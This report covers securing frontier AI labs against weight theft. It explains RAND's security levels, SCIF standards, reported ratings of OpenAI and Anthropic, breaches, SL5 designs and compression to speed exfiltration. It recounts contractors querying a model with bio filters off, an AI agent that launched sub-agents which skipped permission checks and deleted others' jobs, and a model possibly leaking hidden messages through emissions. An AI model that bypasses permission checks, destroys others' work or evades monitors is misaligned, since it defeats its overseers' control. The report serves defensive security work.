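# Whether AI companies should be secured like military facilities, and what that would cost

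## What AI companies need to protect and what military-grade security consists of

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models that are among the most capable of their time. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns, and anyone who has the file can run the model without its developer. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how such files could be stolen, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes of storage, which would fit on a few ordinary drives. Because copying the file would leave the original in place and the service running, the company might not discover the theft for years, if ever.

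According to RAND, by early 2024 one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably a second, had leaked and could not be recovered. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral.

AI companies protect their files much as other technology firms do. Governments protect their most sensitive information differently, with vetted staff, shielded buildings, isolated networks and strict rules about who may know what. People in AI policy now debate whether AI companies should do the same, usually under the imprecise term "military-grade protection." How strong the case looks depends heavily on which asset a company is protecting, and from whom.

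### What a company stands to lose

Weights get most of the attention because stealing them would spare a rival the chips, data and know-how needed to reproduce them. The rival could use the stolen copy with only the model's basic structure, which it might infer from the file itself, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per 750 words or so at 2024 prices. The developer's safeguards and monitoring would no longer apply to the copy.

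Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, and they sit in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), says that such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen insight is worth little without chips and engineers, but a thief who has both may value it above any single model, because it improves every model trained afterwards. Insights are also far harder to protect than a file of several terabytes, because some of the most important ones fit into a short explanation. Experts at a workshop held for the report thought that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

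Training data is less valuable to a thief because companies scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Attackers can tamper with the machines in a data centre or disable the whole site, but they cannot copy the hardware over a network.

Besides theft, AI companies need to protect against sabotage and interruption. Sabotage means altering data, code or weights so that a model malfunctions, perhaps only when it meets a particular trigger. Interruption means stopping the work, whether by a cyberattack, a cut power line or a bomb. The defences against these harms overlap only partly. Encryption, radio shielding and caps on outgoing traffic help prevent theft but do very little to stop a saboteur from getting something into the system. To guard against sabotage, a company needs control over its suppliers, regular comparison of its systems with a known clean copy,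 and a second person to approve changes. To guard against interruption, it needs fences, spare power and a second site, though no company has its own air defences against bombing. Careful staff vetting is unusual because it helps against all three harms.

Some measures conflict with each other. Keeping a spare copy of the weights at a second site protects against loss in a fire but adds another copy that could be stolen. The strictest level on RAND's scale prioritizes secrecy over uptime, so technicians may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even when a critical system has failed.

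US government guidance has started with the computer systems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones: computation, storage, user access and management. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort, and these include most of what people associate with military security.

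### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study behind the cost figures above, sets out the scale that later work on AI security has built on. The scale covers the theft of weights but not sabotage or interruption, so a high rating does not guarantee that a data centre would survive an attack.

The scale starts from the attacker. Nevo and colleagues define five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation:

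- OC1 is one person with some professional training, several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 is one broadly capable professional with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some tools already to hand.
- OC3 is ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. Insiders also belong here: a disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access.
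- OC4 is 100 people from several trades, including spies and specialists in physical entry, with a year, up to $10 million and the powers of a state, such as legal cover and the interception of communications.
- OC5 is 1,000 people whose skills run years ahead of public knowledge, with several years and up to $1 billion.

The classes describe operations rather than countries. The leading states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. The threat a company faces from a given state therefore depends on how highly that state prioritizes stealing its weights, which outsiders can only guess.

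Nevo and colleagues count 38 methods of attack, in nine groups. Four groups are familiar from ordinary computer security: running hostile code, often through a "zero-day" (a flaw still unknown to the software's maker); stealing or guessing login details; breaking the access-control system; and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten and badly protected copy of the model. A fifth group is specific to AI and includes reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining four are wiretaps and other ways of reaching protected data or networks; physical entry, up to armed break-in and military takeover; tampering in the supply chain; and human intelligence, which means bribery, extortion and agents who apply for a job.

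Experts then scored how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with basic defences. Bribery scores 1 for the two lowest classes, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for every class below the level of a state, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. An armed break-in scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. The experts did not treat an air gap, the complete absence of a network connection between a protected system and the outside world, as a full defence, and scored digital access across one at 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5.

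These numbers are rough. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND presents the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. The experts agreed fairly well about criminals but much less about states, and most evidence of what top state operations can do is secret.

Five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the defences against the five corresponding classes of attacker, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

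SL1 stops amateurs with basic measures, namely regular software updates, two-factor authentication and a reputable cloud provider with its own locked buildings. At SL2 a company applies standard security practices thoroughly. It keeps weights on servers and off laptops, admits only authorised people to its data centres, logs every sensitive interaction and pays outsiders to test its defences. SL2 includes no specific measures against dishonest employees, though RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

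SL3 is meant to protect against insiders. Few people have access to the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and the company runs a programme to spot staff who may be turning against it. It also keeps two independent layers of defence, so that a single failure does not expose everything. SL4 is meant to protect against ordinary state operations. At critical points, the company builds the limits into hardware instead of relying on software. It also isolates the store of weights, bans personal devices nearby, tests its employees' integrity from time to time, vets its investors and increases the number of independent layers to four.

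One SL4 measure is to physically limit how fast data can leave the room that holds the weights, so that such a large file takes a long time to steal. If the weights fill two terabytes and the only line out is capped at one megabit per second, a thief using the entire line would need about six months to send them, and would have to go unnoticed throughout. The same cap would hardly slow the theft of a page of notes on how the company trained the model. Even for weights, RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

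At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except where the company is using them to serve customers. Everyone who enters is supervised, engineers verify key hardware with formal mathematical methods, and software comes from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security and explicitly calls for protection equivalent to that given to the most closely held US intelligence.

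RAND (2024) stated that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to achieve all of it. The hardest case is a model that customers reach over the internet, which RAND judged impossible to defend against the most capable attackers at the time. RAND suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, or until about 2029, but offered that figure only as an example. It also doubted that companies would do the work unprompted. The experts disagreed about what the top levels require. Some held that SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others held that no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

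Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suppose that most frontier developers may already have many of the measures at the lower security levels. Designs for the top level have started to appear, including RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a plan for buildings used only to run finished models.

### A visit to a classified facility

The rules that SL5 borrows come from US intelligence, whose most tightly held material is called sensitive compartmented information, or SCI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires them to process, store, use and discuss SCI only inside an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. This requirement is in its directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), generally known as ICD 705. Secret and top-secret papers without the SCI label go into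 a different kind of space, called a "collateral" area, according to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024).

Long before arriving, a visitor needs a security clearance, which is a government decision, made after an investigation, that the person may see classified information. ODNI (2008) sets the policy on who is eligible for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The visitor must also need the information for a particular task. Compartmentalisation applies that principle to everyone, so that each person has only the information needed for their own work. Even two colleagues with identical clearances may therefore be unable to discuss what they do.

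Many secure facilities have at least one outer barrier, such as a fence with a controlled gate or an office building with its own alarms and lift controls. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) treats such layers as "security in depth". They make it more likely that an intruder will be noticed early, and where they exist an official may allow guards up to 15 minutes to respond to an alarm.

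ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) bar radio transmitters, including mobile phones, unless a competent specialist has judged the risk low and the accrediting official has agreed. Each facility has one main door, with a combination lock that meets a federal specification. While people are working inside, an automated entry system checks at least two forms of identification, such as a badge and a PIN, although in a small facility a colleague who recognises the visitor by sight can do this instead.

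The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's standard SCIF wall is three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-deadening fill between them and sealant along the top and bottom. Where staff leave papers out overnight and the site has no outer layer of security, builders add steel mesh or plywood. Only vaults require eight inches of reinforced concrete, or steel plate where concrete will not fit. A SCIF wall keeps conversations from being overheard outside and shows visible damage if someone breaks through, but stopping a determined assault depends on the people who respond to the alarm.

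Some walls also contain foil to block stray signals from electronic equipment, which an eavesdropper may be able to record and analyse to recover what the equipment was processing. The standards for preventing these leaks are called TEMPEST. They cover radio emissions, power lines and other stray signals, including sound and vibration. WBDG, a building-design reference, gives the example of a phone whose motion sensor picks up a user's keystrokes. A certified specialist decides whether a room needs shielding. It is best to ask before construction, because adding shielding afterwards costs far more.

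Within the SCIF there may be smaller compartmented areas. In the strictest type, everyone with free access must have had a formal briefing on every compartment in the room, and others may enter only after staff have locked the material away and stopped discussing it. The most sensitive networks have an air gap. Certain actions may also fall under a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part so that one bribed or angry employee cannot act alone, but each such action must then wait until a second person is free.

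An outside accrediting official reviews a SCIF's design before construction begins and must approve the finished facility before anyone uses it for SCI. If a facility cannot meet the standard, a different official must decide whether to grant a waiver, because ODNI's directive forbids the same person from doing both. Builders must be US companies that staff the work with US citizens or other legally protected residents, and any exceptions require extra precautions.

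The government has been slow to upgrade even the rooms that belong to or serve its intelligence agencies. ICD 705 let existing SCIFs continue under the rules in force when they were last accredited. According to the Security Industry Association (SIA, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence in January 2025 required all SCIFs in the United States to meet the directive's requirements by the end of 2028. That deadline is 18 years after the directive first appeared.

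### Rooms, bases and laboratories

"Secured like a military facility" can mean at least three things. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building for handling secrets, and it can occupy one floor of a commercial office block. A military base is territory guarded by troops who can meet force with force. It may contain SCIFs, but most of it lies outside them, and a base does not by itself stop a clerk from walking out with a drive. A weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos, which belongs to the Department of Energy rather than the armed forces, is a research institution where thousands of scientists work under classification rules. An AI company's research offices most resemble the laboratory, while its data centres, which are huge and thinly staffed, pose the security problems of a base.

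Ordinary commercial practice, for which RAND's lists for SL1 and SL2 are a fair guide, looks like this beside the stricter measures:

| Area | Ordinary commercial practice | Classified facilities and RAND's top levels | Main harm countered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Security training, monitoring of devices on the network | Government clearance, integrity tests, limits on travel | Theft, sabotage |
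| Knowledge | Access according to job, informal need to know | Formal compartments with separate briefings | Theft |
| Entry | Guarded data centre, visitor log | Two-part identity check, alarms with a response force, supervision of everyone inside | All three |
| Phones and other devices | Reports of lost devices, separate guest network | Ban on unapproved transmitters and devices | Theft, sabotage |
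| Building | Standard offices and server halls | Soundproof walls, radio shielding where a specialist requires it | Theft |
| Network | Encrypted connections to the internet | Air gap around the most sensitive systems | Theft, sabotage |
| Sensitive actions | Logs and strong login checks | Two-person rule | Theft, sabotage |
| Suppliers | Review of vendors' security | In-house or exceptionally trusted software and hardware | Sabotage, theft |
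| Outside checks | Paid testers, rewards for reported flaws | Government accreditation before first use | Theft, sabotage |
| Continuity | Backups and recovery tools | Secrecy ahead of uptime | Interruption (worse protection at the top levels) |

A company with enough money could copy much of the stricter column on its own. The construction rules for SCIFs are public, and the company could hire guards and disconnect its networks. But only a government can grant a clearance, and under ODNI's standards a SCIF project must have an accrediting official as its sponsor from the start. Without a sponsor, a company could build the same walls, but no official would be responsible for telling it if the room was inadequate.

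## How well OpenAI and Anthropic are protected in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, at least one level below what RAND prescribes against ordinary state operations. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not confirm the Financial Times report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

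Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered far too low against a state as capable as China (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and later became deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models.

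Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews. According to Faisal, the company said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reason to treat the rating as rough, but not necessarily too low, because an outside reviewer could underrate a company that keeps its best defences secret or overrate one whose staff ignore the written rules. Press accounts give only an overall level, so readers cannot tell which parts of SL3 each company fails to meet.

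Anthropic has given other outsiders more access. In October 2026 it gave researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, the same kind of access to internal systems that employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR reviews the safety of the AI, not the company's defences against theft, but Anthropic could answer its own objection by giving RAND similar access.

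Also on 4 December, The New York Times reported that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI hacking tool called Artex to get into sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Reuters could not confirm that report either. If it is right, even agencies that follow the government's own rules for protecting secrets have failed to keep out the attackers whom AI companies would have to stop. Two days earlier, the NSA had warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. A mathematical discovery of that kind might fit into a few pages, so a spy could steal it without stealing the model weights.

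### Attackers that Anthropic does not claim to stop

Anthropic's own account of its security is close to the reported rating. In August 2026 the company published a risk report covering February to July, and a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarizes the security parts. Anthropic designed its protection of model weights to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. The company says no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop such attackers.

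Anthropic's statement about its rivals is weaker evidence than its admission about itself, because it has only a limited view of their networks and its own weakness looks less embarrassing if they share it. However, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post, puts the frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim.

Anthropic calls its present protections ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3". Despite the similar name, ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3 in how it treats insiders, a main concern of SL3. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which contains its public safety commitments, at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. It called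 the revision minor. The change narrowed the standard just before the company had to meet it, as Anthropic announced later that month that the ASL-3 protections were in force.

A company whose security policy doesn't cover threats from capable insiders will struggle to fully reach SL3. Rosen's judgement is therefore consistent with Anthropic's policy, although RAND and Anthropic may distinguish ordinary insiders from sophisticated ones differently.

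Anthropic recommends stricter security for the industry than it claims to have achieved itself. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 calls on developers to guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. The policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it would like all companies to be required to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry. This split makes commercial sense, because a company that isolates its systems slows down relative to competitors that don't.

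In its August report, Anthropic gives three reasons it expects the weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies. AI models, which attackers can also use, are improving faster than defences. And as the company closes easier routes to a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more closely or hindering distillation (training another model on its outputs), stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

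The reliance on outside providers had already led to a dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the companies whose machines hold them. Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which the paper takes to include teams at the companies that host its weights. It concludes that Anthropic is probably breaking its own policy, because Anthropic probably could not keep out a determined team from the company that owns the machines.

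The argument about hosts is strong because a cloud provider's staff control the buildings and the hardware. Encryption that keeps the weights unreadable even while the chips are using them would weaken this argument, but only if the provider could not tamper with the encryption. The charge of a broken promise is less certain because it depends on a policy text that the writer admits is somewhat ambiguous, and on a judgement about what an espionage team could do. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, left a note on the post that the writer was unsure how to interpret.

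### Measures the companies say they have

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports more than 100 security controls, some meant to keep attackers out and others to detect them as they move through the network towards the weights. Most follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations. The one Anthropic considers more specific to AI is a cap on outgoing data, which it described in May 2025 as preliminary.

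The August 2026 report lists ten controls:

- limits on how fast data can leave
- approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights
- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
- physical security keys for logging in
- authorisation of each device
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be located
- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts
- a network divided into separate segments
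- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of privileged commands from unapproved network locations

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but blacked them out in the public version and did not reveal which six. This is sensible because a list of weak points would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether, for example, the two-person approval covers every copy of the weights or only most of them.

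Some of Anthropic's earlier plans resemble the rules of a classified facility more closely. A non-binding list it published in October 2024 included several clearance levels for employees, compartments for different types of asset, and separate permissions for sensitive material such as training techniques. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Staff who did need direct access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and accept a time limit. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders, sweep its offices for listening devices and hire people to try to break in.

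Anthropic said at the time that many of the measures on that list were already in place. They only partly resemble military practice, because a company can invent its own clearance levels but no government investigator or accrediting official backs them. Compartments are still worthwhile for training techniques, since a cap on outgoing data does little to protect those.

Much of the public detail about OpenAI's security comes from the press. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had tightened security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI restricted sensitive projects to staff formally admitted to them, used fingerprint scans at some office doors, kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked unapproved connections to the internet. The newspaper had reported a year earlier that OpenAI, Google and other companies were screening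 recruits more strictly for fear of Chinese espionage.

In November 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Unlike most software engineers, former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit employees. They cannot bring their old agencies' classified threat reports with them, so Rosen wants the government to be more involved.

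### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have promised

The other large American developers set out their commitments in safety frameworks published or revised in 2025. The commitments are hard to compare because each company chose its own standard.

Google DeepMind tied its framework to RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks and up to SL4 for models able to automate AI research. It warned that it might adopt such measures only if other developers did too. Of the three companies, it came closest to naming a level of security that a state would struggle to beat, but only for a future kind of model.

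xAI described its goal as preventing theft by a motivated attacker who does not work for a state, which is close to the scope of Anthropic's ASL-3. Meta promised protection against hacking and theft for its most dangerous models as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. An outsider could hardly show that Meta had broken that promise, since the company decides what is practicable. Meta had also published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, and for those models theft was not a concern.

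In 2025, none of the three companies promised to protect the models it was then running from a determined state. A framework is in any case only a statement of intent, and none of the companies has been through anything like SCIF accreditation.

### Known break-ins and what the intruders got

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times revealed the incident in July 2024, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists it among the industry's lapses. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board. They did not tell the public, because no customer data was involved, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

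So the intruder stole some algorithmic insights, or at least fragments of them, but no weights. The fragments' value depends on what the employees had written. Engineers tend to discuss the problems they have just solved, and a competitor could find such conversations useful without seeing the code.

The more recent case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted the company to a problem on its human feedback platforms, where contractors help to train and test models. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They then used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This access was possible for several weeks. For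 about two of those weeks, the contractors could also access Mythos Preview, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The contractors did not get the weights or any customer data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. They could query the model until Anthropic cut off their access. Someone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model indefinitely on other machines.

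*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post, gives a slightly different account, in which an unauthorised group of users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. This may well be the same event, since the month, the model and the contractor route all match, but Anthropic has described the culprits as contractors themselves.

Either way, the intruders bypassed the defences that Anthropic had built for its weights. Anthropic later acknowledged that the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from very low to low. RAND's reviewers had no access to internal systems, so they could not reasonably have been expected to find a flaw in a platform that Anthropic's own assessors had overlooked.

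Outsiders also break in with permission. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that someone used Claude to get into ChatGPT in September 2026 as part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes help a company find flaws before an enemy exploits them, so a successful test is not in itself a sign of poor security. But this one shows that one company's model can help attack another's systems.

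### Why the lack of a confirmed theft proves little

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that an outside attacker had broken into a frontier AI company and stolen its model weights. The Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted as leaks got out through people or organisations that had received them legitimately. A Google engineer stole secrets about AI chips and software, but not model weights.

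This record would be reassuring if a theft were likely to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 30% chance that some state had stolen a leading model's weights. A year without reports would lower that estimate to about 4% if such a theft had a 90% chance of becoming known, but only to about 26% if it had a 20% chance.

The lower figure is probably nearer the truth. A spy service that stole the weights would want to keep using them secretly, and the company might not notice the theft, or might not disclose it. OpenAI's 2023 break-in stayed out of the news for more than a year, and the company had no customers to notify because their data was untouched. Weights could also be stolen without affecting customer data, and announcing the theft would alarm investors and invite regulation.

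Companies may also not notice when their protections fail. Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from a tip. Its August report describes another failure on the same platforms, where traffic from feedback vendors ran without the biological filters from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had to use a different tool to review the conversations it had kept, and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

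A third incident in that report took place on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task there, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The staff found out because the jobs were gone, a sign that a thief who only copied files would not have left.

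## Two designs for AI facilities meant to resist a state

A company that might not notice a thief needs some defences that work without anyone watching. Two American groups published designs for such defences in 2026. Both aim at SL5, the security level for withstanding the most capable states' highest-priority operations. The SL5 Task Force drafted a standard for the places where a company trains, studies and uses its own models. RAND designed a data centre solely for running models that have finished training.

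### An option for 2028 or 2029

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy organisation. It began in March 2025 and had around 40 people two months later, according to Thiergart (2025) in the talk *Security*. By March 2026 its technical group alone had 100 members from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. That month Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which no company is required to follow. They thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, but add that these people do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

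The standard is meant to give companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company that prepares in time should be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company that expects isolation to slow its research can then wait until the danger justifies the slowdown. But no company can construct buildings, redesign a chip and train security staff in six months, so the first version of the standard covers only the measures that take years to arrange and leaves most ordinary security rules to later versions.

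Thiergart and colleagues based the draft on a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, adding stricter instructions where they thought the catalogue fell short. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has examined the same catalogue and several other common standards for gaps. It considered the simplest case, a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models, and warned that the problem becomes much more complicated when there are other owners and uses.

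The schedule may be too slow. The drafters mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, when a model would earn more doing research inside the company than serving customers. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be one or two years from building its successors by itself. If Amodei is right, a facility that opens in 2029 will be at least a year late. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page introducing the project, the SL5 Task Force concedes that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research does.

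### The isolated network and its enclaves

The draft divides a site into red zones and black zones. Any machine with network access to protected information must be in a red zone, and so must any desk from which someone uses it. Black zones have no network path to protected information. They may be in the same building as red zones, and staff could use them for email, video calls and other office work.

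The red zones house the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped from the outside world but can span several sites. It could include a data centre in one state and a research office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines.

The network contains weight enclaves, which hold the weights of the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to those weights for training, running the models or studying their inner workings. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Less dangerous models and the experiments that AI models write and run themselves stay outside the enclaves. This separation lets the company apply its strictest rules to a small part of the system and give researchers more freedom in the rest.

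Red zones follow ICD 705, the intelligence directive on building SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, with windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following a colleague in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is left out, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. The 5-minute limit presumably applies to a hall of running servers, since staff can't lock it in a container.

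A company that only wants to protect its weights and encryption keys needs to follow fewer of ICD 705's rules than one that also wants to protect its research methods and prevent sabotage. Soundproof walls, for instance, are important for keeping conversations about training techniques secret but do little to protect a file of weights that is several terabytes in size.

Unlike government practice, the draft would have the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, accredit the building, and would replace security clearances with the company's own vetting levels. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt it, because a security officer who fails a finished building delays their own employer's most valuable project, a conflict of interest that a government official would not have.

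The red zone blocks stray radio signals, and inside the enclaves, the racks that process sensitive models also need shielded cabinets. These cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. They guard against eavesdroppers and also against the AI, since an advanced model might be able to send a hidden message by varying the machines' emissions. The draft leaves open whether the full 100 decibels are necessary.

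The draft also requires hardened, alarmed conduit for all enclave traffic that leaves a red zone, encrypted or not, whereas a standard SCIF needs it only for unencrypted lines that leave the facility. Data sent between facilities must pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers. If a spy finds or plants a flaw in one device, the other still keeps the data unreadable. The idea comes from an NSA practice known as the "Rule of Two". A breakdown in either device can cut the connection, however, and how to provide spares safely is another open question.

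### Chips that refuse their host

An AI chip normally gets its programs and data from an ordinary computer called a host. An intruder who takes over the host can often access whatever the chip is processing. The draft requires the chip itself to control which parts of its memory the host can read, through a setting that even an administrator with full control of the host cannot change.

Data would reach the chip already encrypted. The chip would block the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypt the data, process it, encrypt the result and only then restore the host's access. Traffic between chips would also be encrypted. Each chip would have an identity key installed at the factory, prove to other chips that it was running approved software, and run only programs with a valid signature.

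Despite the signatures, an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, or engineers could fuse many small operations into larger programs and examine each as a whole. They are unsure whether either remedy will work for everything a company does with its models.

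Chips on sale in early 2026 did not meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security promises. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on running models in other companies' data centres, finds that the security of weights in chip memory "remains largely unaddressed". It proposes breaking up and shuffling the weights in memory, which would make a stolen snapshot harder to piece together. This would help a company that has to use existing hardware, but it is much weaker protection than a chip that denies access altogether.

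This is probably the part of the draft most likely to miss the 2028 date. A company with enough money can hire builders and order shielded cabinets, but it cannot add a security feature to a chip after the design has gone to the factory, so it has to persuade the chip maker years earlier. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research what AI security most needed. Hardware protection for weights and data during use ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Both were listed as things for the field to build or put in place.

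### What a cap on outgoing data buys

The last defence in Thiergart and colleagues' draft is the physical cap on outgoing data that RAND already lists at SL4. Hardware would enforce the cap, so it would still restrict an attacker who had taken over all the software and escaped every monitor.

They have not set a speed, so these figures are only an illustration. If a model has two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and the company stores each one in a single byte, the file is 2 terabytes. Sending it out would take about 231 days over a line that carries 100 kilobytes a second, but less than half an hour over a common data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second.

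The same line carries text quickly. A token, the unit in which language models read and write, is about four characters of English, so 100 kilobytes a second is roughly 25,000 tokens a second, or nearly 19,000 words, which is more than any research team could read. The cap works because weights are far larger than answers, and the drafters say that a company needs other controls if this is not true of its work.

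Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could make a model's weights 16 to 100 times smaller before transferring them. Ordinary compression has to leave the model fast enough to use, but a thief can ignore that limit and repair the damage later with some extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

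The lower figure has better support than the higher one. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model of 1.5 billion parameters by a factor of 16, and after repair its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model of 7 billion parameters dropped further, from 70.5% to 61.2%, when compressed by a factor of only about seven, though they put much less into repairing it. The claim for much higher ratios rests largely on how closely a larger model's compressed numbers matched the originals, without a full test of what the repaired model could do. Frontier models are far larger still and may compress better or worse.

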